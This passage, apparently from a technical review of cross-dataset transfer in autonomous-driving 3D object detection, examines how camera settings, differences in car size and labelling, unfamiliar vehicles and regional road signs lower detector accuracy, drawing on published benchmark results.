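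| nuScenes | 39° | 2.82 | 27 m |
| Lyft | 60° | 1.73 | 44 m |

Benchmarks tolerate only much smaller errors than these. If a car 4.5 m long faces directly away from the camera, a predicted box of the right size placed 0.8 m too near or too far has an IoU just under 0.7 with the true box. The nuScenes benchmark allows errors of up to 4 m at its loosest setting, but a 35% error in distance exceeds that for any car more than about 11 m away.

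The direction of the error depends on how the images are resized. The example assumes that both sets are scaled to the same height. At full size, nuScenes images are 900 pixels tall and KITTI images are 375, so nuScenes has the longer focal length in pixels (about 1,270 against 716). A KITTI model given full-size nuScenes images would place the car in the example at about 11 m, not the 27 m estimated there.

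A known change of lens is easy to correct, and working out the correction requires no images from the new city. To test KITTI-trained detectors on nuScenes, *MonoCD* (2024) resized the images and divided the directly predicted distances by 1.361.

The correction doesn't remove every distance error, though. The detector that Shi and colleagues trained on KITTI uses the pinhole relation, with the focal length as an input, but its average distance error was still 1.14 m on KITTI and 2.39 m on nuScenes. For cars more than 40 m away, the average error rose from 2.59 m on KITTI to 8.65 m on nuScenes.

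Some of the remaining error may come from cars being taller in nuScenes than in KITTI. Li and colleagues report that the average labelled car is 1.52 m tall in KITTI and 1.71 m in nuScenes. A detector that used KITTI's average height to estimate distance would place nuScenes cars 11% too near, or 3.3 m at a distance of 30 m. The measured error between 20 and 40 m averaged 2.84 m, so car height could plausibly explain much of it. But the test has no nuScenes-trained detector for comparison, so some of the error may come from the nuScenes images being harder.

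### Raising and lowering the camera

Kumar and colleagues isolated the effect of camera height in the CARLA simulator. They trained GUP Net, a single-image detector, on 25,000 images taken from the height of a car. They then tested it in another simulated town with the camera at the same height, 0.70 m lower and 0.76 m higher, to cover vehicles from small robots to trucks. They also replaced parts of the predicted boxes with their true values, a method called oracle substitution, to find which parts were wrong. All scores are 3D AP at an IoU of 0.7.

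| Detector | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUP Net | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| With true box sizes | 10.3 | 56.2 | 7.2 |
| With true distance | 34.8 | 70.0 | 39.0 |
| With true distance, sideways and vertical position | 65.4 | 82.4 | 80.7 |
| GUP Net trained at the test height | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |

Changing only the camera's height removed more than 80% of the detector's score. The loss is even larger when measured against the in-target reference in the last row, at 61.5 points for the lower camera and 55 for the higher one. The reference itself improved at both heights. A higher camera may see more because fewer objects block its view, but Kumar and colleagues couldn't explain the improvement at the lower height.

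Supplying the true distance restored 25 to 32 points, but supplying the true box sizes restored almost nothing. True distance also added 16 points at the training height, so some of the errors it corrects don't come from moving the camera. Correcting the position in all three directions restored far more than correcting distance alone, probably because a wrong distance moves the box along the camera's line of sight, which also shifts it sideways and vertically.

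On average, GUP Net placed objects only 0.53 m too far away with the lower camera and 0.63 m too near with the higher one. Either error is most of the 0.8 m allowed at an IoU threshold of 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, which allows about 1.5 m for the same car, raising the camera reduced AP much less, from 76.5 to 41.0.

These averages also suggest that GUP Net relies mostly on clues other than where a car meets the road. Suppose a detector used only the ground formula and still assumed a camera height of 1.5 m after the camera was raised to 2.26 m. It would place a car 20 m away at 20 × 1.5 / 2.26 = 13.3 m, an error of almost 7 m. A car's apparent size hardly changes with camera height, so using that clue may have kept GUP Net's errors small.

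### Why the distance errors have opposite signs

Kumar and colleagues offer two theorems about changing the camera's height by ΔH. One covers networks that learn distance directly. It assumes that the predicted distance falls linearly, by β metres for each pixel an object's centre moves down the image. Raising the camera moves the centre down by fΔH/z pixels, so the prediction changes by −βfΔH/z. The network therefore underestimates distance from a higher camera and overestimates it from a lower one, as GUP Net did.

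The other theorem covers networks that use the ground formula with the camera's new height. It predicts an error of about +fΔH/(v − v0), so raising the camera makes objects seem too far away and lowering it makes them seem too near.

The proof of this second theorem drops a shift in the image as negligible, although the shift matters as much as the change in height that the proof keeps. When the camera rises, the point where the car meets the road moves down the image by fΔH/z pixels. If the formula includes both this shift and the new height, it gives exactly the right distance. The theorem therefore describes a network that uses the new height but predicts the contact point in its old place. In the earlier example, such a network would place the car at 1,270 × 2.26 / 95 = 30 m instead of 20 m.

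Something similar happened in the simulation, though to a much smaller degree. A version of the detector that used only the ground formula placed objects 0.80 m too near with the lower camera and 0.55 m too far with the higher one. The network had probably learned from images taken at a single height where to expect the contact point.

CHARM3R averages the two kinds of estimate so that their errors partly cancel. This brought the average distance error close to zero at both new heights, but AP rose only to 19.5 for the lower camera and 27.3 for the higher one, less than half the reference scores. The average error can be near zero even when individual errors are large, because overestimates and underestimates offset each other.

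Ordinary driving datasets differ in camera height by much less than this, by about 0.2 m in earlier studies according to Kumar and colleagues. If the error grows in proportion to the change in height, as the first theorem predicts, a 0.2 m difference would cause an average distance error of less than 0.2 m. Height therefore probably explains little of the loss between two datasets recorded from cars, but it could be a serious problem for a company that moves its software from cars to buses.

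GUP Net made almost no correct detections in a real-world test of a larger change in camera height. It was trained on nuScenes, where the camera was 1.51 m above the road, and scored 18.4 on nuScenes cars at an IoU of 0.5. It scored 0.02 on cars in CODa, a dataset recorded on a Texas university campus by a robot with a camera at 0.75 m. The lens, the surroundings and the labels also changed, so this result doesn't show how much height contributed.

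### Detectors with several cameras

Self-driving cars usually combine images from several cameras, but changes in lenses or mounting can still cause problems. In *Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) simulated a car with six cameras arranged as in the nuScenes dataset. They recorded each scene simultaneously from the original and altered camera positions, keeping the streets, traffic and lenses the same.

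| Change to the cameras | AP before | AP after | Average position error before | Average position error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted by 5° | 81.1 | 49.1 | 0.23 m | 0.74 m |
| Raised by 0.65 m | 84.8 | 28.0 | 0.21 m | 1.36 m |
| Raised, shifted sideways and lengthwise, and turned by 5° | 84.7 | 30.1 | 0.21 m | 1.36 m |

Adding the other changes to the change in height did no further harm. Errors in box size grew much less than errors in position, as in the single-camera simulation.

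Detectors of this type receive each camera's lens settings and position as inputs. This didn't protect them, presumably because the inputs never varied in training, so the network had no examples of how a different position changes the image.

Differences in camera tilt between real cars may matter more than differences in camera height. With a focal length of 1,270 pixels, tilting a camera up by 1° moves everything near the middle of the image down by about 22 pixels. A detector that used only the ground formula would then place a car 20 m away at about 16 m. Raising the camera by 35 cm would cause the same error.

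Changes of viewpoint also affect models that produce a top-down map of the road and vehicles instead of boxes. *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect and is the source of the CARLA images that Kumar and colleagues extended. Its remedy was to add artificial views from the new camera position to the training data, which requires knowing that position in advance. When Kumar and colleagues trained GUP Net on images from both the original and the lower height, it improved at the lower height but still failed at the higher one.

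### Training on more than one lens

Adding data from more cities can make a model worse if the data comes from different cameras. In *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Zhang, Kumar and Liu (2026) compared MonoCoP, a detector that makes no allowance for different lenses, with MonoIA, their version of it that receives an encoded description of how each focal length affects the image. The scores are 3D AP for each dataset.

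| Training data | MonoCoP, KITTI | MonoCoP, nuScenes | MonoIA, KITTI | MonoIA, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset only | 24.0 | 7.4 | 24.4 | 8.1 |
| KITTI and nuScenes | 17.3 | 6.2 | 26.5 | 9.8 |
| KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo | – | – | 28.9 | 11.5 |

Adding nuScenes data lowered MonoCoP's KITTI score by almost 7 points, mostly because the lenses differed. Rescaling all distances to match one imaginary standard lens brought MonoCoP's scores back to 23.2 on KITTI and 7.4 on nuScenes, even though the datasets still differed in their cities, cars and labels.

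Training MonoIA on nuScenes as well as KITTI, with larger images, raised its KITTI score from 24.4 to 26.5. Some of that gain came from the larger images, because adding nuScenes at the KITTI-only model's image size raised the score only to 25.1.

A detector trained on images from many lenses also needs each lens's focal length as an input. Zhang and colleagues resized KITTI images to imitate four focal lengths and trained MonoCoP on the mixture, which lowered its score on ordinary KITTI images from 23.6 to 21.7. They trained MonoIA, which does receive the focal length, on the same four. At 1,200 pixels, a focal length neither detector had trained on but which lies between two they had (1,100 and 1,300), MonoIA scored 20.5 and MonoCoP 13.5.

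The focal length also has to be accurate. An error of 15 pixels, which is 1% to 2.5% of the focal lengths tested, lowered MonoIA's score from 24.1 to 19.0 and MonoCoP's from 22.5 to 15.4. A 2% error in focal length misplaces a car 40 m away by 0.8 m, which is enough to miss an IoU threshold of 0.7. A lower score in a new city could therefore be due to a slightly miscalibrated camera rather than the city itself.

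### How much of the loss is not geographic

Chang and colleagues also moved detectors between real datasets. Their method trains the detector so that neighbouring cameras agree on the distance to anything both can see, and it uses no images from the target dataset. The scores are nuScenes-style AP for cars (all vehicles in Waymo), which doesn't count errors in box size.

| Source and target | Direct transfer | With their method | In-target reference | Share of loss recovered |
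|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft to nuScenes | 10.2 | 28.1 | 47.5 | 48% |
| nuScenes to Lyft | 11.2 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 43% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 3.2 | 32.6 | 47.5 | 66% |
| nuScenes to Waymo | 4.0 | 34.9 | 55.2 | 60% |

The method recovered between 43% and 66% of the loss without any data from the new place. Besides correcting for the camera, it trained the model on images with changes such as resizing, cropping and different brightness. On the move from Lyft to nuScenes, such changes alone raised AP from 10.2 to 22.1. Scores on the source datasets rose by less than 4 points, so a generally better detector doesn't fully explain the recovery.

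The rest of the loss includes any camera error the method failed to correct, as well as differences in labelling, so it isn't necessarily geographic either. Camera equipment probably accounts for at least half of the loss in most of these tests, but nobody has measured its share directly. Researchers could do so by recording the same streets with two sets of real cameras, as Deng and colleagues did with three lidars.

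Geography can explain even less of the drop in the single-camera test by Li and colleagues. Their nuScenes-trained detector scored zero on KITTI, even at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They then corrected for the lens by training on rescaled images, adjusting distances for the size of a pixel and removing the distortion that comes with a different field of view. This made the detector usable at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it still scored only 0.6.

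Supplying the true height of each car raised that score to 9.8, and supplying all three dimensions raised it to 10.3, about the same as a detector trained on KITTI. The comparison slightly favors the detector given true sizes, because the KITTI-trained detector had to predict its own. Still, once the lens and the box sizes were right, the test showed no clear loss from German roads, scenery or weather. True sizes recovered nearly all of the loss that remained after the lens correction, and height accounted for most of that recovery. They had barely helped in CARLA, where the cars stayed the same.

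## How much do differences in car size matter?

Wang and colleagues considered car size the main obstacle to transferring detectors between their five datasets, and it is still the best-known explanation for why lidar detectors fail in another country. *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) cites their finding as a reason for handling trucks and pedestrians according to their size. There is strong evidence that boxes of the wrong size lower a detector's score by many points, but weaker evidence that the cars themselves are the cause.

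### Found but boxed wrongly

A detector can score low because it misses cars or because it boxes them badly. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues trained the detector PointRCNN on each dataset, tested all five versions on KITTI and gradually lowered the IoU threshold. Below about 0.4, the versions trained elsewhere scored about as well as the one trained on KITTI, which shows that they had found the German cars but drawn poor boxes around them.

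A lidar records only the sides of a car that face it. If the car ahead is driving in the same direction, most of the points lie on its rear, and the detector has to estimate its length from the cars it trained on. On KITTI, a Waymo-trained detector still predicted boxes close to the car sizes in Waymo's data.

A detector that assumes the wrong car size can miss a car even when it gets the position and heading right. According to four years of sales figures, the average car sold in Germany was 4.40 m long, 1.79 m wide and 1.49 m high, and the average car sold in the United States was 5.15 m long, 1.93 m wide and 1.75 m high. Suppose a detector draws a box the size of the average German car around the average American car, with the heading and the centre of the base correct. Seen from above, the box covers 7.9 of the car's 9.9 square metres, an IoU of 0.79, and the detection counts as correct.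 In 3D, it covers 11.7 of 17.4 cubic metres, an IoU of 0.67, and the detection counts as a miss. Drawing the American-sized box around the German car gives the same two IoU values.

The labelled boxes differ in size even more than the cars sold do. When KITTI's average box is placed inside Waymo's, the two have an IoU of 0.62 from above and 0.53 in 3D, so KITTI's box fails both tests.

### What correcting the size recovers

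Wang and colleagues first used oracle substitution. When a predicted box overlapped a real car with an IoU above 0.2, they replaced its size with the car's true size but kept the box's predicted heading and base centre.

They also developed statistical normalisation, which needs only the average car size in the target. It subtracts the source's average length, width and height from the target's and adds the differences to every labelled car in the source data. It then stretches or shrinks the lidar points inside each car's box to fit, and trains the detector further on the altered scenes. Adapting from KITTI to Waymo makes every car 91 cm longer, 49 cm wider and 26 cm taller.

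These are PointRCNN's 3D AP scores for unobstructed cars within 30 m:

| Source and target | Direct transfer | With true sizes | After normalisation | In-target reference | Reference with true sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Waymo | 11.9 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 85.3 | 86.2 |
| KITTI to Lyft | 51.8 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| KITTI to Argoverse | 27.7 | 65.7 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 77.3 |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 13.3 | 33.5 | 23.9 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
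| Waymo to KITTI | 13.1 | 78.2 | 48.7 | 82.5 | 84.6 |
| Lyft to KITTI | 39.4 | 58.4 | 72.1 | 82.5 | 84.6 |
| Argoverse to KITTI | 33.9 | 59.2 | 46.1 | 82.5 | 84.6 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 13.4 | 63.9 | 35.6 | 82.5 | 84.6 |

Giving the detector the true car sizes recovers 65 of the 73 points lost from KITTI to Waymo, or 89%. From Lyft to KITTI, it recovers 44%. From KITTI to Argoverse, it recovers 126%, so this figure can't be the share of the loss caused by size. It can exceed 100% because the reference detector also has to predict sizes, and it too improves when given the true ones.

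Giving both detectors the true car sizes makes the comparison fairer. This shrinks the original gap between them by 88% from KITTI to Waymo, 61% from KITTI to Argoverse and 39% from Lyft to KITTI. Size errors clearly matter in all eight moves, but calling them "the main obstacle" is much more accurate for some moves than for others.

The Lyft result is also odd because normalisation, which uses only an average, beat the true sizes by almost 14 points. This may be because substituting the true size leaves the centre of the box where it was, while normalisation retrains the detector and so can correct the centre too. If a detector places the nearest corner of an average KITTI car correctly but draws a box of Lyft's average size, the centre is 42 cm too far along the car and about 15 cm too far across it. Seen from above, the IoU is just under 0.70, and giving the box its true size around the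 same wrong centre lowers it to 0.68. But the same reasoning predicts a poor result from Waymo to KITTI, where true sizes worked very well, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Adding the average difference in car size to each predicted box, without retraining, worked badly between countries. From KITTI to Waymo, it raised the bird's-eye-view score from 45.2 to 86.1, but the 3D score only from 11.9 to 16.2. From Lyft to KITTI, the 3D score fell from 39.4 to 4.7. Wang and colleagues explain that a detector already adjusts its boxes partway to the cars it sees, so adding the full difference overcorrects.

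Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes raised the KITTI-trained detector's score to 70.9, compared with 53.3 from normalisation. The detector probably learns from those scenes how sizes vary from car to car, along with any other differences between the two datasets.

Most of the evidence that size matters also comes from one detector, PointRCNN. Wang and colleagues tested a second, PIXOR, but published size corrections only for PointRCNN. PIXOR's BEV score fell to 28.3 from KITTI to Waymo and 9.8 from Waymo to KITTI, against references of 87.2 for both. Resampling each scan to a fixed number of points, as PointRCNN does, lowered the KITTI-to-Waymo score to 13.4 but raised the Waymo-to-KITTI score to 28.6, so the points in the scans also affected how well PIXOR transferred.

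### Bigger cars or bigger boxes?

Wang and colleagues repeated statistical normalisation with the difference in sales figures, which labelling rules can't affect:

| KITTI-trained detector tested on | Direct transfer | Normalised with dataset averages | Normalised with sales figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | 51.8 | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 32.8 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
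| Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 22.8 |

On Lyft and nuScenes, the sales figures work about as well as the labels, which is good evidence that larger cars caused much of that loss. On Waymo, the gain is 41 points with the labels but 11 with the sales figures. Both make the cars 26 cm taller, and the labels make them 91 cm longer, compared with 75 cm for the sales figures. The largest difference is in width, where the labels add 49 cm and the sales figures add 15 cm. Much of the well-known result from KITTI to Waymo therefore seems to come from Waymo's wide boxes, which probably reflect how the cars were labelled more than how wide they are.

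Width also stands out when a detector trained on Waymo is tested on KITTI. In *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) scored the detector PV-RCNN on one dimension at a time, requiring an IoU of 0.85 along that dimension. On cars that KITTI rates as easy, the Waymo-trained version scored 73.9 for length, 89.0 for height and 12.1 for width. The KITTI-trained version scored above 90 on all three.

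The difference in width between German and American cars on sale is too small to cause this. Widths of 1.79 m and 1.93 m give an overlap of 0.93, which passes easily. The average labelled widths in KITTI and Waymo give an overlap of 0.77, which fails.

A detector could get a passing height score on a typical KITTI car without measuring its height. KITTI's average height is 85.5% of Waymo's, so drawing Waymo's average every time would be close enough. In the normal 3D test, a box with that height error would need an IoU of 0.82 from above to reach 0.7 overall, which leaves little room for other errors. This helps explain why PV-RCNN scored 75.4 from above but only 25.1 in 3D.

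Size errors also lower scores considerably between datasets from the same country. A PointRCNN trained on Argoverse, from Miami and Pittsburgh, scored 40.2 on Waymo's data from California and Arizona. With true sizes, it scored 74.7. Normalisation raised the score only to 49.2, perhaps because an average correction can't help a detector tell a hatchback from a bus, and Waymo labels both as vehicles. Labelling seems a likelier cause of most of the 35-point gain from true sizes than regional differences in cars, though the cars may well differ too.

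### Changing the anchor

Many detectors start from an anchor, a template box that the network shifts and rescales to fit each object. Engineers usually make the anchor about as large as the average object in the training data. Because the network predicts each size relative to the anchor, giving a trained network a smaller anchor shrinks all the boxes it predicts, without retraining.

Eskandar and colleagues used this to test how much of a drop in score depends on car size. They trained detectors on cars only, then searched for the anchor that scored best in the target. Because the search used the target's labels, the scores show how much a good size correction could recover. A team without local labels should expect to recover less.

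| Detector | Waymo to KITTI, before and after | Waymo to nuScenes, before and after | nuScenes to KITTI, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 16.4 / 66.8 | 18.7 / 21.3 | 5.0 / 41.6 |
| PointPillars | 10.5 / 65.1 | 21.0 / 23.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 18.3 / 59.5 | 19.5 / 21.3 | 8.7 / 29.0 |
| PV-RCNN | 9.7 / 40.9 | 20.1 / 22.3 | 14.8 / 26.7 |

SECOND gained 50 points on the transfer from Waymo to KITTI, where average box sizes differ greatly, but less than 3 from Waymo to nuScenes, where the averages are within 8%. The loss on nuScenes must have other causes, most likely its sparser lidar.

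In a more detailed search of anchor sizes for the transfer from Waymo to KITTI, SECOND started at 11.1 with an anchor 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.56 m high. Shortening the anchor to 3.6 m raised the score to 24.6. Narrowing the anchor to 1.3 m raised the score to 65.0, and reducing its height to 1.5 m added another 3 points. Width again made the largest difference, although its 40-point gain might have been smaller if the length had not already been corrected.

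The best anchor is 1.3 m wide, narrower than any ordinary car and well below KITTI's average of 1.62 m. It is this narrow because it offsets what SECOND learned on Waymo. SECOND had trained with a 1.6 m anchor on Waymo boxes that averaged 2.11 m, so it had learned to widen the anchor by about 32%. Widening a 1.3 m anchor by the same proportion gives 1.7 m, which is close to KITTI's average.

Smaller anchors worked better even when a detector trained on nuScenes was tested on Waymo, where cars are slightly larger. Eskandar and colleagues trained SECOND with three different anchors, and each time the best anchor for testing had a slightly smaller volume than the one used in training, though the gains were only 1 to 4 points. If the detector's boxes had been too small for Waymo's cars, larger anchors should have worked better, so the best anchor is not a reliable measure of the difference in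 car size.

Anchor size matters much less for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars. When SECOND was trained on all three classes at once and moved from Waymo to KITTI, tuning the anchors raised its score from 9.9 to 65.7 for cars, but from 41.4 to 46.1 for pedestrians and from 22.7 to 25.4 for cyclists. Average pedestrian height varies by only 9 cm across the five datasets that Wang and colleagues compared.

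### Training on cars of many sizes

If the target's average car size is unknown, a team can try random object scaling, which randomly enlarges or shrinks the source cars and their points during training so that the detector can't rely on one typical size. In tests by Eskandar and colleagues, this raised the score of SECOND, trained on Waymo, from 16.4 to 41.9 on KITTI. But it lowered the score from 18.7 to 14.1 on nuScenes and from 57.4 to 49.0 on Waymo itself, because random scaling removes a clue that is useful wherever the typical size is roughly right.

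Removing anchors doesn't solve the problem either. CenterPoint, which predicts an object's centre and size directly, scored 13.9 when trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, slightly worse than SECOND. Random scaling raised its score to 34.5. Zhang, Lee and colleagues also tested TransFusion-L, which replaces anchors with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It scored 35.3 on easy KITTI cars after training on Waymo, compared with 82.6 after training on KITTI.

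Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *CornerPoint3D*, compared random scaling with statistical normalisation on two detectors. The KITTI scores are for moderately difficult cars.

| Source and target | Detector | Direct transfer | Random scaling | Normalisation | In-target reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | SECOND | 9.3 | 38.3 | 55.5 | 72.1 |
| Waymo to KITTI | CenterPoint | 13.1 | 44.2 | 56.7 | 73.6 |
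| nuScenes to KITTI | SECOND | 11.8 | 20.0 | 14.3 | 72.1 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | CenterPoint | 8.3 | 20.6 | 18.1 | 73.6 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | SECOND | 16.1 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 22.6 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | CenterPoint | 16.7 | 16.2 | 18.0 | 30.7 |

Normalisation recovered more than 70% of the loss from Waymo to KITTI but only 4% to 15% from nuScenes to KITTI, even though nuScenes cars are 75 cm longer than KITTI's on average. A large difference in size therefore doesn't guarantee that resizing the training cars will help. nuScenes has few lidar points on each car, so a detector trained on it may make errors that resizing can't fix.

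### Looser thresholds

How much size matters also depends on how strict the test is. The German box around the American car fails at an IoU of 0.7 and passes at 0.5. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025), which moved detectors between KITTI and the CARLA simulator, similarly reports that the loss was considerably smaller on measures that depend less on box size, such as one based on heading.

At the looser threshold, an IoU of 0.5 for cars, other differences can matter more than car size. *MUSDA* (Lu, Khatounabadi and Radha, 2026) moved BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar, from nuScenes to Waymo. It scored 25.8 with no adaptation. The score rose to 34.2 after aligning the coordinates, 44.0 after also removing the lidar's intensity values, 50.6 after then removing velocity, and 61.0 after matching the class definitions. A detector trained on Waymo scored 78.8, so these four steps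 recovered about two thirds of the loss without any explicit size correction.

The average nuScenes "car" is 5.43 m long in Lu and colleagues' data but 4.64 m in Wang and colleagues' data, presumably because Lu and colleagues counted trucks and buses as cars to match Waymo. This 79 cm gap is slightly larger than the difference in average length between cars sold in Germany and the United States.

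### The side that faces the sensor

Zhang, Guan and colleagues question whether a detector needs a car's full size. Avoiding a collision mainly requires locating the nearest surfaces of other vehicles, which are the surfaces lidar can detect. Ordinary IoU doesn't measure how closely a box matches those surfaces. If the German box lies anywhere inside the outline of the American car, its IoU from above is 0.79, whether or not the two rears line up.

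They propose a score of 1 / (1 + G), where G is the sum of three distances in metres: the error at the nearest corner and the errors along the two sides that meet there. For an American car ahead and slightly to one side, a German box with the same centre is off by 0.38 m at the nearest corner, about 0.38 m at the rear and 0.07 m at the side. G is then 0.83 and the score is 0.55, which fails at a threshold of 0.7. If the box instead shares the car's nearest corner, the score is 1.

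Correcting size helps much less by this measure. A detector with well-sized boxes can still misjudge the distance to the back of the car ahead. From Waymo to KITTI, size normalisation raised SECOND's ordinary 3D AP from 9.3 to 55.5, but its AP for the near surfaces rose only from 10.9 to 20.5. Adding a stage trained to place the nearest corner raised the near-surface AP to 34.2, compared with 53.3 for a detector trained on KITTI.

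## What must a model recognise that its training city did not have?

Cars in Germany and the United States differ in size, but a detector trained in either country has a class for them. Roads in Dhaka or Hyderabad also carry auto-rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis), cycle rickshaws, cargo tricycles and handcarts, and the detector's training data may have no label for any of these. Some signs, lane markings and traffic lights also look different in a new city, and others look the same but mean something else.

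### Road users outside the class list

Most detectors assign each object a class from a fixed list. COCO, a large set of everyday photographs on which many detectors are first trained, has 80 classes. These include bicycles, cars, motorcycles, buses, trucks, elephants and giraffes, but not auto-rickshaws, handcarts or kangaroos.

If a detector has no class for auto-rickshaws, no score threshold will make it label one correctly. Suppose it gives an auto-rickshaw a score of 0.45 for "car", 0.25 for "motorcycle" and less for everything else. It misses the rickshaw if it only reports objects that score above 0.5, and reports a car if the threshold is 0.4.

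A detector can also draw the wrong bounding box. It might split a loaded cargo tricycle into a bicycle and a truck, or merge three rickshaws parked close together into a bus. If it labels a man pulling a handcart as a pedestrian and misses the cart, the planner may treat the two metres behind him as free road. Lidar still records points on the cart, so a separate check for unidentified obstacles could prevent a collision. That check wouldn't help predict where the cart will go.

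Misclassifying an object can also make its predicted motion wrong, because prediction models often take the class as an input. In *IDD*, which introduced the India Driving Dataset, Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) note that auto-rickshaws behave very differently from cars and that their movements depend less on lanes and traffic lights. Suppose a model predicts that a "car" will stay in its lane, but the object is an auto-rickshaw drifting sideways at 1 m per second. After three seconds, it is 3 m from its predicted position, about the width of a lane.

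Animals can cause a different error, in which the system misjudges distance. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that Volvo's engineers were having trouble with kangaroos, which figure in about 20,000 car accidents a year in Australia. The system could identify elk and moose, according to CGTN's *Volvo's self-driving car "confused" by hopping kangaroos*. The Drive explains that it used the point where an animal appeared to stand to estimate the animal's distance, so a kangaroo's hopping made the estimate wrong. Tests in Sweden hadn't revealed the problem because moose stay on the ground.

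If a level camera is 1.5 m above the road and a kangaroo 20 m away has its feet 0.5 m off the ground, the ground formula places the kangaroo 30 m away. When the kangaroo lands, the estimate drops to 20 m, as if the animal had rushed towards the car.

Some local animals also have few photographs to train on. *Endangered Alert* (2024) describes a roadside detector for cassowaries, large flightless birds in Australia. Its training set included only 89 ordinary web images of the birds. Most of the training images came from the system's own field recordings, which it labelled automatically.

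### Tests on Indian roads

Datasets from South Asia give an idea of how much a standard class list leaves out. IDD has 10,004 images from Bengaluru, Hyderabad and their outskirts, labelled with 34 classes, including auto-rickshaws, animals and billboards. *IDD-3D* (2022) adds lidar and has 17 object categories. BadODD, a Bangladeshi dataset described in *Automatic Vehicle Detection using DETR* (2025), has 78,943 objects from nine districts, labelled with 13 classes.

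*The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) sorts vehicles in images from Bengaluru's street cameras into 14 classes. Three-wheelers were one of the three most common classes, but detectors trained on COCO didn't recognise them. The same group later released a larger dataset in *BMD-45* (2026) and used it to test detectors trained on other traffic-camera datasets.

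Detectors trained elsewhere also do badly on vehicles they have classes for. The tests below score only classes that the source and target share. The IDD score is mean IoU, which compares the pixels a model assigns to each class with the labelled pixels. The other scores are mean average precision (mAP), averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Source | Target | Classes scored | Score | In-target reference |
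|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, Europe | IDD, from a car | 16 classes, including road, car and sky | 34 | 70 |
| COCO, everyday photographs | Bengaluru street cameras | Car, bus, truck | 40 | 67 |
| UA-DETRAC, Chinese traffic cameras | Bengaluru street cameras | Car, bus, van | 34 | 84 |
| TrafficCAM, Indian street cameras | Bengaluru street cameras | Five, including auto-rickshaws | 47 | 80 |

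Unfamiliar vehicles can lower a detector's precision on familiar ones. If a street has ten cars and six auto-rickshaws, and the detector finds nine of the cars but also labels four rickshaws as cars, its precision for cars is 9/13, or 69%.

Tests on street cameras change the viewing angle as well as the vehicles. A camera on a pole is 4 to 8 m above the road and a dashcam is 1 to 2 m above it, so a detector trained on images from one must recognise vehicles from an unfamiliar angle in images from the other. UA-DETRAC also uses fixed cameras, but its 1.21 million bounding boxes show only about 8,250 different vehicles, because it follows each one through many frames.

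The TrafficCAM result is a useful check. That dataset comes from Indian street cameras and includes auto-rickshaws, but a detector trained on it still scored 32 points below the reference. Sharma and colleagues blame its small size and narrow range of viewpoints. If a move within India can cost 32 points, foreign vehicles probably don't explain all of the 50-point loss from China. (The two tests score different classes, so the difference of 18 points isn't a measure of the effect of moving country.)

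The move from Cityscapes to IDD involves fewer other differences, because both datasets use forward-facing cameras on cars, and IDD's annotators practised on Cityscapes images until their labels matched the originals with more than 95% accuracy. The largest loss was on buses, where the Cityscapes model scored 19 and a model trained on IDD scored 78. Indian buses look different from European ones, which is a plausible cause.

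The Cityscapes model scored 68 on Indian sky, against a reference of 97, while a model trained on BDD100K, an American dashcam dataset, scored 94. The Cityscapes model's low score therefore probably came from the camera or the limited range of weather in its training data, rather than from anything particular to Indian sky. The same causes could have lowered its scores on other classes.

The loss was smaller in the other direction. A model trained on IDD scored 49 on Cityscapes, 27 points below the reference, compared with a 36-point loss from Cityscapes to IDD. IDD's more varied streets may make better training data, but the smaller loss could also be because IDD has about twice as many labelled images.

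There seem to be no comparable detection tests from Latin America or Africa, so nobody can say how badly a detector trained in Europe does on, for example, Nairobi's minibus taxis. *Robusto-1 Dataset* (2025) contains 200 five-second clips from three cities in Peru, but it was built to compare how people and AI models answer questions about a scene.

### Signs and lane markings

Most of Europe follows the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals. The United States has its own Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), whose signs rely more on written text.

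| | Most Vienna Convention countries in Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Triangle with a red border | Yellow diamond |
| Speed limit | Number in a red circle, usually in km/h | Number under the words "speed limit" on a white rectangle, in mph |
| No overtaking | Two cars in a red circle | The words "do not pass" |
| Line between opposing traffic | Usually white | Yellow |

Many countries mix the two styles. Ireland and Australia use yellow diamonds for warnings, and Norway paints its centre lines yellow. Britain puts speed limits in red circles but gives them in miles per hour. A "30" sign in London looks much like one in Berlin but means 48 km/h, so a model can read the number correctly and still get the limit wrong.

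The colour of lane markings can mislead a model about the direction of traffic. A model trained in the United States may learn that yellow lines separate opposing traffic and white lines separate lanes going the same way. On a German two-lane road, where the centre line is white, it could mistake the oncoming lane for a second lane in its own direction. At German roadworks, temporary yellow lines replace the white ones, and the model could mistake a yellow line for the centre of the road.

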